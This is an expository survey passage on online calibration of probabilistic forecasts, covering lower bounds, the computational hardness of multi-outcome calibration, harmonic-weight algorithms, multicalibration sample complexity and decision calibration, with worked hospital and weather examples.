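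### Why no forecaster can do better than $\sqrt T$

Qiao and Zheng showed that coin flips do not force an error of order $\sqrt T$, even though the number of heads varies by that much. The *residual* is the number of rainy days so far minus the number predicted. If a fair coin decides the weather for a million days and the forecaster says 50% for the first half, the residual will typically be about 350 in one direction. If there has been more rain than predicted, the forecaster then says 50.2% until the residual is gone, which takes about 175,000 days.

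These later forecasts have a total bias of about 350 in the opposite direction from the earlier ones. A gradual test's weights at 50% and 50.2% differ by at most 0.002, so the two biases nearly cancel and the test detects a bias of only about 350 × 0.002 = 0.7. The forecaster can keep the expected distance to calibration to $O(\log^{3/2}T)$ by repeating this correction over shorter and shorter periods.

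Qiao and Zheng's own adversary also flips a fair coin, but it stops flipping once the residual is large and makes the remaining days all wet or all dry. The forecaster must therefore make corrections throughout. Keeping the residual below about 100 over a million days requires shifting the forecasts by about 0.01. A test can detect about 0.01² = 0.0001 of error per day, or 100 in total. In general, this gives a lower bound of $\Omega(T^{1/3})$, well below the upper bound of $O(\sqrt T)$.

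Ji and Gu's *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* closed the gap in November 2026. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra developed part of the proof under their guidance. Their adversary makes corrections more expensive by letting the chance of rain follow the residual. If $S_{t-1}$ is the residual before day $t$, the chance of rain that day is

$$q_t=\frac12+\lambda S_{t-1},\qquad \lambda=\frac{3}{4\sqrt T}.$$

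Once the residual reaches $\sqrt T/3$ in either direction, the adversary fixes the weather for the remaining days, as Qiao and Zheng's does.

Over a million days, a residual of 200 raises the chance of rain to 65%. To reduce the residual by 0.01 a day, the forecaster must say 66%. The test with weight $\frac12-p$ then detects (0.5 − 0.66) × (0.65 − 0.66) = 0.0016 a day. If the chance of rain stayed at 50%, the same correction would mean saying 51%, and the test would detect only 0.0001 a day.

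The proof compares two quantities over the days before the weather is fixed. Let $A$ be the total of the test with weight $\frac12-p$, and let $S$ be the final residual. On average over all random choices,

$$\mathbb E[A]=\mathbb E\sum_t\big[(q_t-p_t)^2-\lambda S_{t-1}(q_t-p_t)\big],$$

$$\mathbb E[S^2]=\mathbb E\sum_t\big[q_t(1-q_t)+(q_t-p_t)^2+2S_{t-1}(q_t-p_t)\big].$$

The forecaster can keep $S^2$ small only by making the last term of the second line negative, but this makes the last term of the first line positive. Adding $\lambda/2$ times the second line to the first cancels both, which leaves

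$$\mathbb E[A]+\frac\lambda2\,\mathbb E[S^2]\;\ge\;\frac\lambda2\,\mathbb E\sum_t q_t(1-q_t).$$

The chance of rain stays between 1/4 and 3/4, so each term on the right is at least 3/16. If the residual never reaches the limit, the right-hand side is at least $9\sqrt T/128$. The left-hand side is at most the expected value of $A+|S|/2$, which a permitted test with weight $1-p$ or $-p$ can detect. If the residual reaches the limit, a test with constant weight detects at least $\sqrt T/3$. Ji and Gu combine the two cases to prove that every forecaster's expected smooth calibration error is at least $9\sqrt T/155$.

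The same bound holds when the adversary must choose all the weather in advance, because it can simulate the game using the forecaster's average forecast for each day. Randomising does not help the forecaster here, since the largest total among the tests in the proof is at least as high on average for the random forecasts as it is for the average forecasts.

Since the smooth calibration error is at most twice the distance to calibration, the distance must be at least $9\sqrt T/310$ on average. For a million rounds this is about 29, while the algorithm of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues guarantees at most 2,001. The growth rate is therefore known to be $\sqrt T$, but the best constant multiplying it could be anywhere between about 0.03 and 2.

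## Forecasting many outcomes at once, where computation becomes hard

For a model that chooses among ten diagnoses, the calibration error compares each announced list of probabilities with the observed frequencies and adds up the ten absolute differences. (With two outcomes this sum is twice the error used so far, because it counts each miss once for rain and once for dry weather.)

A list of forecasts like the interval algorithm's grows very quickly with the number of outcomes. Suppose every possible forecast must be within 0.1 of one on the list, adding up the differences across all outcomes. Two outcomes need only 11 forecasts, and three need 120. With ten outcomes, even the 92,378 forecasts that use multiples of 10% are too few, because rounding ten probabilities to the nearest 10% can change them by 0.5 in total. The forecaster needs multiples of 2%, which give about 12.6 billion forecasts.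 For $d$ outcomes and an error of $\varepsilon$, the list needs about $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ forecasts, which is $10^{10}$ in this example.

Each forecast must also recur often enough for random variation in the outcomes to average out. If ten diagnoses are equally likely, about 570 patients are needed to bring the total difference between their observed frequencies and the forecast down to 0.1, on average. If all 12.6 billion forecasts are in use, that requires about seven trillion patients, or about 20 million years at a hospital that diagnoses 1,000 patients a day.

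Finding the right forecast on the grid also becomes harder. With two outcomes, the forecasts lie on a line, so a program can use binary search, but lists of ten probabilities have no such order. Abernethy and Mannor therefore asked in *Does an Efficient Calibrated Forecasting Strategy Exist?* (2011) whether any efficient algorithm is calibrated for more than two outcomes.

### From forecasts to Nash equilibria

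Hazan and Kakade gave a partly negative answer a year later in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*. They considered deterministic forecasters that are weakly calibrated, meaning they need to pass only tests whose weight changes gradually with the forecast. They showed how to use such a forecaster to solve a famous problem in game theory.

In a two-player game, each player chooses one of $d$ actions, and the two choices determine both payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of randomised strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action with probability one third. Every such game has an equilibrium, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in large games.

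In Hazan and Kakade's program, the forecaster predicts which pair of actions the players will choose, so there are $d^2$ possible outcomes. Each round has three steps.

1. The forecaster announces a probability for every pair of actions.
2. Each player reads the forecast of the other player's action and works out a best response to it.
3. The program draws an action from each player's response, and the forecaster sees the resulting pair as the outcome.

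At the end, the program picks one round at random, replaces that round's forecast with a nearby grid point, and returns the players' responses to that point.

Suppose the forecast for rock-paper-scissors is that both players will probably choose rock. Both then choose paper, and the forecast is wrong. A calibrated forecaster can't keep making this mistake. If it often announces a forecast $p$, the players' actions in those rounds must match $p$ on average. Each player is responding to $p$, so each is choosing almost the best response to what the other does. Their responses are therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium.

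This argument needs players who respond in nearly the same way to nearly equal forecasts, because weak calibration doesn't separate such forecasts. An ordinary best response can jump from rock to paper after a tiny change. Hazan and Kakade therefore have each player average the best responses to all forecasts within a distance $\delta$. A larger $\delta$ makes the responses steadier but worse. They choose $\delta=\varepsilon^{1/3}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the spacing of the grid behind the tests. If the average weak calibration error is at most $F$ and $\varepsilon$ is below $1/d^3$, then with probability above one half neither player can gain more than

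$$4F+22\,d\,\varepsilon^{1/3}$$

by deviating, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

### What the theorem rules out

Finding a Nash equilibrium is one of the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) explains the problem that defines this class, which can be pictured as a search through a network of one-way streets. Every junction has at most one way in and one way out, and a short program computes the neighbours of any junction. Given the start of one street, the task is to find another place where a street starts or ends. Such a place must exist, but the network may have $2^n$ junctions if the program takes $n$-digit binary inputs, so following the street could take exponentially long. A problem belongs to PPAD if a fast method for this task would also solve that problem.

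Goldberg concedes that this is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, since researchers know thousands of NP-complete problems but only a handful of PPAD-complete ones. Cryptographers have since added evidence that PPAD is hard. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several papers that derive this hardness from cryptographic assumptions, including the assumption that "learning with errors" is difficult, on which many newer encryption schemes depend.

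Suppose that, for some constant $c>0$ and every $\varepsilon$, a deterministic forecaster reaches a weak calibration error of $\varepsilon^c$ in total computing time, over all rounds, that is polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Hazan and Kakade conclude that every problem in PPAD would then have a fast randomised algorithm. Few computer scientists believe that such algorithms exist for all of PPAD, so there is probably no such forecaster.

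The theorem does not rule out a forecaster whose computing time is polynomial in $d$ but exponential in $1/\varepsilon$. It concerns very high accuracy, since with ten actions per player, $\varepsilon$ must be about $10^{-10}$ to reduce the term $22\,d\,\varepsilon^{1/3}$ to 0.1. Rough equilibria are easy to compute. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for finding strategies from which neither player can gain more than about 0.31 by switching.

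Hazan and Kakade left open whether a forecaster could efficiently achieve ordinary calibration, which requires randomness, and how many rounds calibration takes with unlimited computing time.

### Averages over many time scales

In *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, Peng (2025) largely answered both questions with a simple forecaster. Each day it chooses at random among several sub-forecasters, each of which announces how often every outcome has occurred in some recent period. One might use the frequencies since 1 January, updated monthly, and another the frequencies since the start of the month, updated daily. Peng divides each period into $1/\varepsilon^4$ parts, each of which is a full period for the next sub-forecaster, and uses $\log(d)/\varepsilon^2$ sub-forecasters.

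Past frequencies can be a poor forecast. Suppose a hospital sees ten diseases in a year, one after another, and all patients have the same disease during each tenth of the year. The yearly sub-forecaster is badly wrong every time, because the current disease had not yet occurred when it last updated. Sub-forecasters with shorter periods soon predict each new disease correctly.

Peng's proof makes this precise using entropy, which measures how unpredictable outcomes are. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs and $\log d$ if all $d$ outcomes are equally common. In the example it is $\log 10\approx2.3$ for the whole year and zero for each tenth. In general, if a sub-forecaster's average error is $e$, the entropy within the parts of its period is lower than the entropy of the whole period by about $e^2/2$ or more. Entropy starts at no more than $\log d$ and cannot fall below zero, so only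 a few sub-forecasters can have large errors. With $L$ of them, the average error is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log d}{L}},$$

which is $1.4\,\varepsilon$ for $L=\log(d)/\varepsilon^2$. Allowing for delayed updates and random draws, Peng proves a bound of $5\varepsilon$.

The computing time per day is only of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The number of days is $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors in the exponent. For any fixed $\varepsilon$ this is polynomial in $d$, whereas earlier algorithms took exponentially many days. But for $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, Peng's formula gives about $10^{930}$ days, far more than the seven trillion the grid needs. The new method needs fewer days than the grid only when there are many more outcomes, as when a language model predicts the next word.

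### Why high accuracy takes so many rounds

Peng also proved that every forecaster needs at least $d^{\Omega(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ rounds. If the error must shrink like $1/d$, the exponent grows like $\log d$, so the number of rounds grows faster than any fixed power of $d$.

The adversary in the proof divides the outcomes into groups and the rounds into seasons. In each season, it picks one outcome from the first group at random, gives it a fixed share of the probability and gives the rest of that group none. It does the same for the second group, with shorter seasons inside each season, and so on. With two outcomes, a forecaster can often cancel an old error by repeating an old forecast. But in this construction, a forecast from another season usually favours the wrong outcome in the first group, so repeating it creates a new error. The forecaster cannot prepare for this because the adversary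 chooses at random. Errors from different seasons therefore mostly add up, even if the forecaster knows the true probabilities in every round.

Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret*, strengthened this bound. They proved that, for some constant $c>0$, an average error of $\varepsilon$ takes more than

$$\exp\!\big(c\,\min\{d^{1/14},\,\varepsilon^{-1/6}\}\big)$$

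rounds. With enough outcomes, the number of rounds must therefore grow exponentially in a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Their proof uses Foster and Vohra's observation that anyone who acts on calibrated forecasts has low swap regret. Researchers already knew of decision problems in which low swap regret takes exponentially many rounds, so calibration must take that long too.

The same paper presents TreeCal, which is almost identical to Peng's algorithm but has a more general proof. The proof compares each average with an imagined one that already includes the part of the period about to begin. A forecaster using these imagined averages would do very well, and the real averages soon differ very little from them. This argument doesn't depend on entropy, so it also covers other kinds of forecast. For example, if forecasts and outcomes are points in a ball and the error is the ordinary distance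 between them, the number of rounds needed doesn't depend on $d$.

These algorithms are consistent with Hazan and Kakade's theorem, which concerns running time polynomial in both $1/\varepsilon$ and $d$. At $\varepsilon=1/d^3$, Peng's forecaster would need about $d^{d^6}$ rounds. It also randomises, and under the usual rules the two players in Hazan and Kakade's argument would have to act before seeing which forecast it drew, so they could not respond to that forecast.

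Peng's lower bound also leads to Hazan and Kakade's conclusion, without any assumption about PPAD. Random rounding turns a weakly calibrated forecaster into an ordinarily calibrated one with almost the same error. If the weakly calibrated forecaster's total computing time were polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$, it could use only polynomially many rounds, which Peng proved is too few for ordinary calibration. For ordinary calibration, then, each forecast can take little computation, but high accuracy requires many rounds.

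### Harmonic weights

In October 2026, Fishelson and Mohri reduced the exponent from about $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$ in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*. Their algorithm replaces the nested periods with the weights 1, 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on. It makes an arbitrary first forecast, then does the following after each round:

1. It computes a weighted average of all outcomes so far, giving the newest outcome weight 1, the one before it 1/3, the one before that 1/5, and so on. It stores the result.
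2. For the next forecast, it draws one of the stored averages at random. The probabilities are proportional to the same weights, again starting from the newest.

Suppose the first three outcomes are 1, 0 and 1. The average stored after the third round is

$$\frac{1\cdot1+\frac13\cdot0+\frac15\cdot1}{1+\frac13+\frac15}=\frac{1.2}{1.533}\approx0.78.$$

| Round | Outcome | Average stored after the round | Probability of announcing it in round 4 |
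|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 13% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.78 | 65% |

With $d$ outcomes, the program computes such an average for each of them.

These weights are spread evenly over time scales, so outcomes from 10 to 100 rounds ago have about the same total weight as those from 100 to 1,000 rounds ago. Peng's sub-forecasters have a similar effect.

Each stored average summarises the outcomes before a certain moment, and the program announces it in the rounds after that moment with probabilities that fall off in the same way. Its calibration error is therefore roughly the difference between a weighted average of later outcomes and one of earlier outcomes. Apart from the division by the total weight, this difference for the average stored after round $s$ is

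$$\sum_t\frac{y_t}{2(t-s)-1},$$

where later rounds have positive weights and earlier rounds have negative ones. Mathematicians call this sum a discrete Hilbert transform. An adversary can make it large for some values of $s$, but the average of its square over all $s$ is at most $(\pi/2)^2\approx2.5$, however long the record. The total weight, meanwhile, grows like $\frac12\log T$. Dividing by it gives an average error of order $1/\log T$, and having $d$ outcomes raises this to $\log d/\log T$. The error is below $\varepsilon$ once $T$ reaches $d^{C/\varepsilon}$ for some constant $C$.

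This bound falls very slowly. Halving the error requires squaring the number of rounds, whereas the interval algorithm for two outcomes needs only eight times as many. Fishelson and Mohri proved that no other weights in an algorithm of this form would improve their bound by more than a constant factor. They came up with the idea of averaging twice themselves, and Google's model Gemini 3 Deep Think helped them simplify it to harmonic weights and develop the proof.

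The algorithm also forecasts $d$ separate yes-or-no events, such as rain in each of $d$ cities, in $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds. All earlier methods for that problem needed a number of rounds exponential in $d$.

The basic guarantee scores every stored average according to its probability. If the calibration test counted only the forecast actually drawn, many averages would come up only once, because the program stores a new one every round, and their errors could not cancel. Fishelson and Mohri therefore keep the same probabilities for a whole block of rounds and treat the block's average outcome as a single outcome. For ten outcomes and an error of 0.1, a block has 8,000 rounds. The computing time is modest because, with the fast Fourier transform, the program needs on average about $d\log^2T$ steps to compute each new stored average.

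### The bounds compared

The last two columns give the number of rounds for an average error of 0.1, with all constants set to 1 and logarithmic factors in the exponents ignored.

| Source | Rounds for an average error of $\varepsilon$ | $d=10$ | $d=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid methods | At most $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{1000}$ |
| Peng; TreeCal | At most $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ | $10^{100}$ | $10^{300}$ |
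| Fishelson and Mohri | At most $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{30}$ |
| Peng | At least $d^{\Omega(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ | 200 | 8 million |
| Fishelson and colleagues | More than $\exp(c\min\{d^{1/14},\varepsilon^{-1/6}\})$ | 3 | 4 |
| Hazan and Kakade | Total computing time not polynomial in both $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ (deterministic weak calibration, if PPAD is hard) | | |

The bound of Fishelson and colleagues matters only when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. Constants in the upper bounds have a large effect because they multiply the exponent. For ten outcomes and an error of 0.1, Fishelson and Mohri's proof gives about $10^{700}$ rounds with its constants included, compared with $10^{10}$ without them. The algorithm may need far fewer rounds than the proof guarantees, but nobody has shown that full calibration over many outcomes is possible in a realistic number of rounds. A hospital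 that needs reliable forecasts of ten diagnoses will have to settle for calibration under a smaller set of tests.

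## Correcting a model only on chosen events

Suppose a doctor uses forecasts of ten diagnoses to choose between antibiotics, surgery and waiting. For each option, the forecasts only need to be right on average among the patients for whom they recommend it. A forecaster can meet this handful of conditions after a realistic number of patients, whereas full calibration would impose a condition for each of 12.6 billion possible lists of probabilities.

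### Outcome indistinguishability

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving for five years. The board receives patient files, the program's forecasts and a list of outcomes. The outcomes are either real or drawn at random using the forecast probabilities. If the board cannot tell which kind it has, it has no evidence against the forecasts.

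What the board can notice depends on its tests. Let $x_t$ be the forecaster's information about patient $t$. A test $a$ gives each patient a weight $a(x_t,p_t)$ between −1 and 1 and averages $a(x_t,p_t)\,y_t$ over all patients. For outcomes drawn with the forecast probabilities, the expected average is the same expression with $p_t$ in place of $y_t$. Forecasts satisfy *outcome indistinguishability* with error $\varepsilon$ if, for every test in a chosen set,

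$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T a(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

For example, a test with weight 1 for patients over 70 and 0 for everyone else checks whether forecasts for older patients are right on average. A test with weight 1 only when the forecast is 70% checks one of the conditions for calibration.

A program can pass the tests without forecasting the true probabilities. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient program can use their files to tell the two halves apart. A forecast of 50% for everyone then passes every efficient test. Dwork and colleagues also consider boards that may run the program on further patients or read its code. Under plausible assumptions about computation, they prove that the size of a program that satisfies such a board cannot be polynomial in the size of the tests and $1/\varepsilon$.

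### Betting against the forecaster

Collina and colleagues describe an online algorithm that passes any finite set of tests. It uses an imagined opponent who bets that the forecaster will fail. The opponent resembles the gambler in Vovk and colleagues' method, but spreads the stake over the tests. Each test appears twice, once with its weights reversed, so the opponent can profit from a bias in either direction. Let $N$ be the number of tests, counting both versions of each, and let $w_t(a)$ be the share of the stake on test $a$, which starts at $1/N$. In each round the algorithm does the following.

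1. For every possible forecast $p$, it computes the net stake $S_t(p)=\sum_a w_t(a)\,a(x_t,p)$. The opponent will win $S_t(p)(y_t-p)$ if the forecast is $p$.
2. It finds a random mixture of forecasts that keeps the opponent's expected winnings at or very near zero for both outcomes, and draws $p_t$ from it.
3. After seeing the outcome, it multiplies each share $w_t(a)$ by $\exp\big(\eta\,a(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, and rescales the shares so that they add up to 1.

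Step 2 is a linear program with one constraint for each of the two outcomes, and it has a simple solution. As in Vovk and colleagues' method, the forecaster announces 0% or 100% if the opponent cannot win against that forecast. Otherwise the stake changes sign between two neighbouring forecasts. Suppose the stake is 0.3 at 40% and −0.1 at 41%. The forecaster announces 40% with probability 1/4 and 41% with probability 3/4, and the opponent's expected winnings are 0.00075 whatever the outcome. A finer grid makes this amount as small as desired.

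Step 3 is a no-regret rule. It moves money towards tests that have been profitable, so the opponent does almost as well as someone who had put everything on the best test from the start. To prove this, let $G(a)$ be the total that test $a$ would have won alone, and let $V$ be the opponent's own total. The sum of $\exp(\eta\,G(a))$ over all tests starts at $N$. In a round where the opponent wins $v$, it grows by a factor of at most $\exp(\eta v+\eta^2/2)$. After $T$ rounds, therefore,

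$$e^{\eta\max_a G(a)}\;\le\;N\,e^{\eta V+\eta^2T/2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \max_a G(a)\;\le\;V+\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

With $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$, the last two terms add up to $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$. The forecaster has kept the expected value of $V$ at about zero, so the largest average bias on any test is at most about $\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$ in expectation. It is below $\varepsilon$ after

$$T=\frac{2\ln N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

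rounds. For a thousand tests and an error of 0.01, this is about 152,000 rounds. A million tests need only about 290,000. Computing time is the tighter limit, because the simplest program updates every test in every round.

If new patients resemble past ones, a hospital can run the algorithm once through its records, save the forecasting rule from each round, and pick one of these rules at random for each new patient. Two identical patients may then receive different forecasts. The hospital can prevent this by fixing the random choice for each possible patient record in advance, which is safe if every record is rare but not if some are common. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) give an example with two equally common kinds of patient, one that never falls ill and one that always does. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if it gives the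 first kind a forecast of 1/3 with probability 2/3 and a forecast of 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second kind. But if each kind always gets the same one of these two forecasts, the average calibration error is at least 1/6.

Noarov and Roth solve this by first estimating a range for the true risk of each kind of patient. The range is narrow for common kinds, and the algorithm may use only forecasts near that range, so holding the random choice fixed does little harm. Their predictor gives identical patients identical forecasts and still needs only about $\log(\text{number of tests})/\varepsilon^2$ records.

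### Multicalibration and its price

Suppose a ward has equally many men and women, and 80% of the women but only 20% of the men develop sepsis. A model that says 50% for everyone is calibrated overall, but badly wrong about both groups. *Multicalibration* requires calibration within each of many, possibly overlapping, groups. If $g(x_t)$ is 1 for members of group $g$ and 0 for everyone else, the average multicalibration error is

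$$\max_g\;\frac1T\sum_p\Big|\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}g(x_t)(p-y_t)\Big|.$$

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) considers a hospital's risk score for choosing patients for follow-up visits. The score may be too high for older patients and too low for patients from a particular clinic. Correcting each group separately fails when groups overlap, because an older patient from that clinic would need two different corrections.

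Multicalibration is a form of outcome indistinguishability with a very large set of tests. A sum of absolute values equals the largest total obtainable by choosing a plus or minus sign for each term. With $m$ possible forecasts there are $2^m$ ways to choose the signs, and each way gives one test per group. For $|G|$ groups, the logarithm of the number of tests is therefore $m\ln2+\ln|G|$. An accuracy of $\varepsilon$ requires about $1/\varepsilon$ different forecasts, so the formula for $T$ gives a number of rounds of order

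$$\frac1{\varepsilon^3}+\frac{\ln|G|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Adding groups makes the problem only slightly harder. Most of the difficulty comes from checking every forecast value separately. The program doesn't have to list all the sign patterns, because each of the opponent's shares is a product with one factor for each forecast value.

In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), Collina, Liu, Noarov and Roth proved that the need for extra data is unavoidable. They consider a hospital learning from past records. Ordinary calibration needs only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ records, since the hospital can give every patient the overall average as a forecast. The same number is enough for a fixed set of groups, because the hospital can use the average for each combination of group memberships. But if the number of groups grows even slowly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, some cases require about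 $1/\varepsilon^3$ records. The number rises steeply with more outcomes. According to Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), the exponent is $d+2$ for forecasts with $d$ free numbers. Ten possible diagnoses have nine free probabilities, which gives $1/\varepsilon^{11}$.

For forecasts made in sequence, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the total error over $T$ days can be forced to be at least of order $T^{2/3}$ with only three groups. In the proof, the forecaster knows each day's true chance of rain, which cycles through about $T^{1/3}$ values. Announcing the true chance every day leaves an error of order $T^{2/3}$. Under ordinary calibration, the forecaster could reduce this error by sometimes misstating the chance. The three groups prevent this by separating the days when the forecast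 is well above the true chance, well below it or close to it. Deliberate overestimates are then grouped only with other overestimates, so their biases add up.

Some applications need less than multicalibration. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, study forecasts that are calibrated overall and right on average within each group, but not necessarily calibrated within each group. Producing these forecasts takes about $1/\varepsilon^{5/2}$ records if the predictor may randomise. The table shows the number of past records needed, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

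| Requirement | Records | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a moderate number of fixed tests | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| Calibration overall and correct averages in each group | $1/\varepsilon^{5/2}$ | 320 | 100,000 |
| Multicalibration, yes-or-no outcome | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Multicalibration, ten outcomes | $1/\varepsilon^{11}$ | $10^{11}$ | $10^{22}$ |

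If there are too many groups to list, a program can still learn a multicalibrated predictor efficiently when it has a fast method for finding the group that best fits a given pattern of errors. Okoroafor shows that checking someone else's predictor can be harder than learning one. For some collections of groups, even estimating a given predictor's multicalibration error is NP-hard, which makes auditing difficult for a regulator.

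Forecasters can do better when the data are less adversarial. The algorithm in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) starts with a single interval from 0 to 1 and halves an interval only after making many forecasts in it. Over $n$ forecasts in an interval of width $w$, rounding can add an error of $nw$, while chance adds about $\sqrt n$. The rounding error exceeds the chance error when $n$ passes $1/w^2$, so the algorithm splits the interval at roughly that point.

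Without groups, and up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm's calibration error over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt T$ if the chance of the event never changes and $\sqrt{JT}$ if the rounds divide into $J$ periods with a constant chance in each. It never exceeds order $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, these figures are 1,000 for a constant chance, 5,000 for 25 periods and 10,000 in the worst case. With groups, the algorithm also does well when the chance changes every day, provided that a simple rule based on the groups predicts it.

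### One event for each action

A doctor has no *swap regret* if replacing every use of one treatment with another would not have improved the results. To guarantee this, forecasts need only *decision calibration*, which means that for each action, they are unbiased across the cases where that action is best according to the forecast.

Suppose patients arrive with abdominal pain, and each has an infection, appendicitis or neither. The doctor values the results as follows.

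| | Infection | Appendicitis | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Surgery | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For a forecast of 60% infection, 10% appendicitis and 30% neither, antibiotics have an expected value of 0.6 + 0.18 = 0.78, compared with 0.28 for surgery and 0.30 for waiting. Antibiotics are also best for a forecast of 40% infection, 30% appendicitis and 30% neither. These are the hundred patients for whom the model recommends antibiotics, with the numbers of cases given in the order infection, appendicitis, neither.

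| Forecast | Patients | Cases predicted | Cases observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 10%, 30% | 50 | 30, 5, 15 | 15, 20, 15 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 50 | 20, 15, 15 | 35, 0, 15 |
| Both together | 100 | 50, 20, 30 | 50, 20, 30 |

Neither forecast is calibrated, but their errors cancel over the hundred patients, so antibiotics achieve exactly the forecast total value of 68. Surgery for all hundred would have achieved 36 and waiting 30, so the doctor cannot gain by replacing antibiotics with either.

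The general proof uses the same cancellation. Let $p_t$ now be the list of forecast probabilities and $y_t$ a list with 1 for the actual outcome and 0 for the others. The expected payoff $u(a,p)$ is a weighted sum of the probabilities in $p$. Over the rounds in which the forecasts recommend action $a$, any other action $b$ satisfies

$$\sum_t u(b,y_t)=\sum_t u(b,p_t)\le\sum_t u(a,p_t)=\sum_t u(a,y_t).$$

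The two equalities hold because the forecasts are unbiased over these rounds, and the inequality holds because $a$ is the best action for each of these forecasts.

The number of events equals the number of actions, however many outcomes there are. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm whose computing time per round is polynomial in the number of outcomes and events. The bias on each event is at most about the square root of the number of rounds in which the event occurs, up to logarithmic factors. Even forecasts equal to the true probabilities would have a bias of that order by chance.

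Three treatments and ten diagnoses give 30 biases to control, or 60 tests counting both directions. Suppose the absolute values of the biases may total at most 0.1 per patient, which allows 1/300 for each. The formula $2\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ then gives about 740,000 patients, or two years at a hospital that diagnoses 1,000 a day. Full calibration on a grid would take about 20 million years at the same hospital.

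Decision calibration ensures only that the doctor could not gain by replacing a treatment everywhere. Among the 50 patients with the 60% forecast, surgery would have achieved 26 and antibiotics only 24, so a doctor who had noticed the pattern could have gained by operating on those patients. Full calibration guarantees that no rule based on the forecast beats trusting it. Decision calibration also depends on the payoffs. A second doctor who considers surgery riskier would act on different forecasts and need another three events. The method of Noarov and colleagues can serve many doctors at once, because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of events.

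Two requirements weaker than calibration cover all payoffs between 0 and 1 at once. U-calibration compares trusting the forecasts only with relying on one fixed forecast. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* defines the calibration decision loss as the largest swap regret of anyone who trusts the forecasts. For yes-or-no outcomes, forecasters can keep both losses to about $\sqrt T$ over $T$ forecasts, which is impossible for the calibration error itself.

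### Correcting a model after training

A hospital that already has a good model can keep it and correct its output. The correction program rounds the model's output to one of $K$ values, such as the multiples of 10%, and keeps a separate copy of a calibration algorithm for each value. When the output rounds to 70%, only the copy for 70% makes the new forecast and later receives the outcome.

This can barely increase the squared error. Consider the $n_{qp}$ rounds in which the old forecast was $q$ and the new one is $p$, and let $\bar y_{qp}$ be the frequency of the event in them. Over these rounds, the old total squared error minus the new one is

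$$n_{qp}(q-\bar y_{qp})^2-n_{qp}(p-\bar y_{qp})^2,$$

because the variation of the outcomes around $\bar y_{qp}$ contributes equally to both. Since $(p-\bar y_{qp})^2$ is at most $|p-\bar y_{qp}|$, the subtracted terms add up to at most $E$, the sum of the copies' calibration errors. Therefore

$$\text{new Brier score}\;\le\;\text{old Brier score}-\frac1T\sum_{q,p}n_{qp}(q-\bar y_{qp})^2+\frac ET.$$

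The middle term can only lower the score, so the score rises by at most $E/T$. The gain is at least as large as the old model's calibration score, because splitting the rounds where the old forecast was $q$ into smaller sets cannot reduce the average squared distance between $q$ and the frequency of the event. Foster and Hart call an improvement of at least this size *calibeating*. Calibeating Tetlock's optimists would lower their Brier score from about 0.38 to about 0.13.

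With the interval algorithm in each copy, $E/T$ is at most $\frac32(K/T)^{1/3}$, or about 0.033 for 11 values and a million rounds. Foster and Hart's simplest procedure has a much smaller extra term. Whenever the old model forecasts 70%, the procedure instead forecasts how often the event has happened so far after a 70% forecast. Learning these frequencies adds at most $K(1+\ln(T/K))/T$ to the Brier score, or about 0.00014 in the same example. But an adversary can make these running averages badly calibrated, so a hospital that also wants calibration on any sequence of outcomes needs the copies.

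Some models have a more complicated output, such as the risks of sepsis, low blood pressure and a raised heart rate over each of the next few hours. For these, the program can group patients by the treatment the old model recommends and make new, decision-calibrated forecasts within each group. For example, among patients for whom the old model recommended surgery, a doctor who follows the new forecasts does at least as well, up to a small error, as one who operates on all of them. The new decisions are therefore at least as good overall as the old ones.

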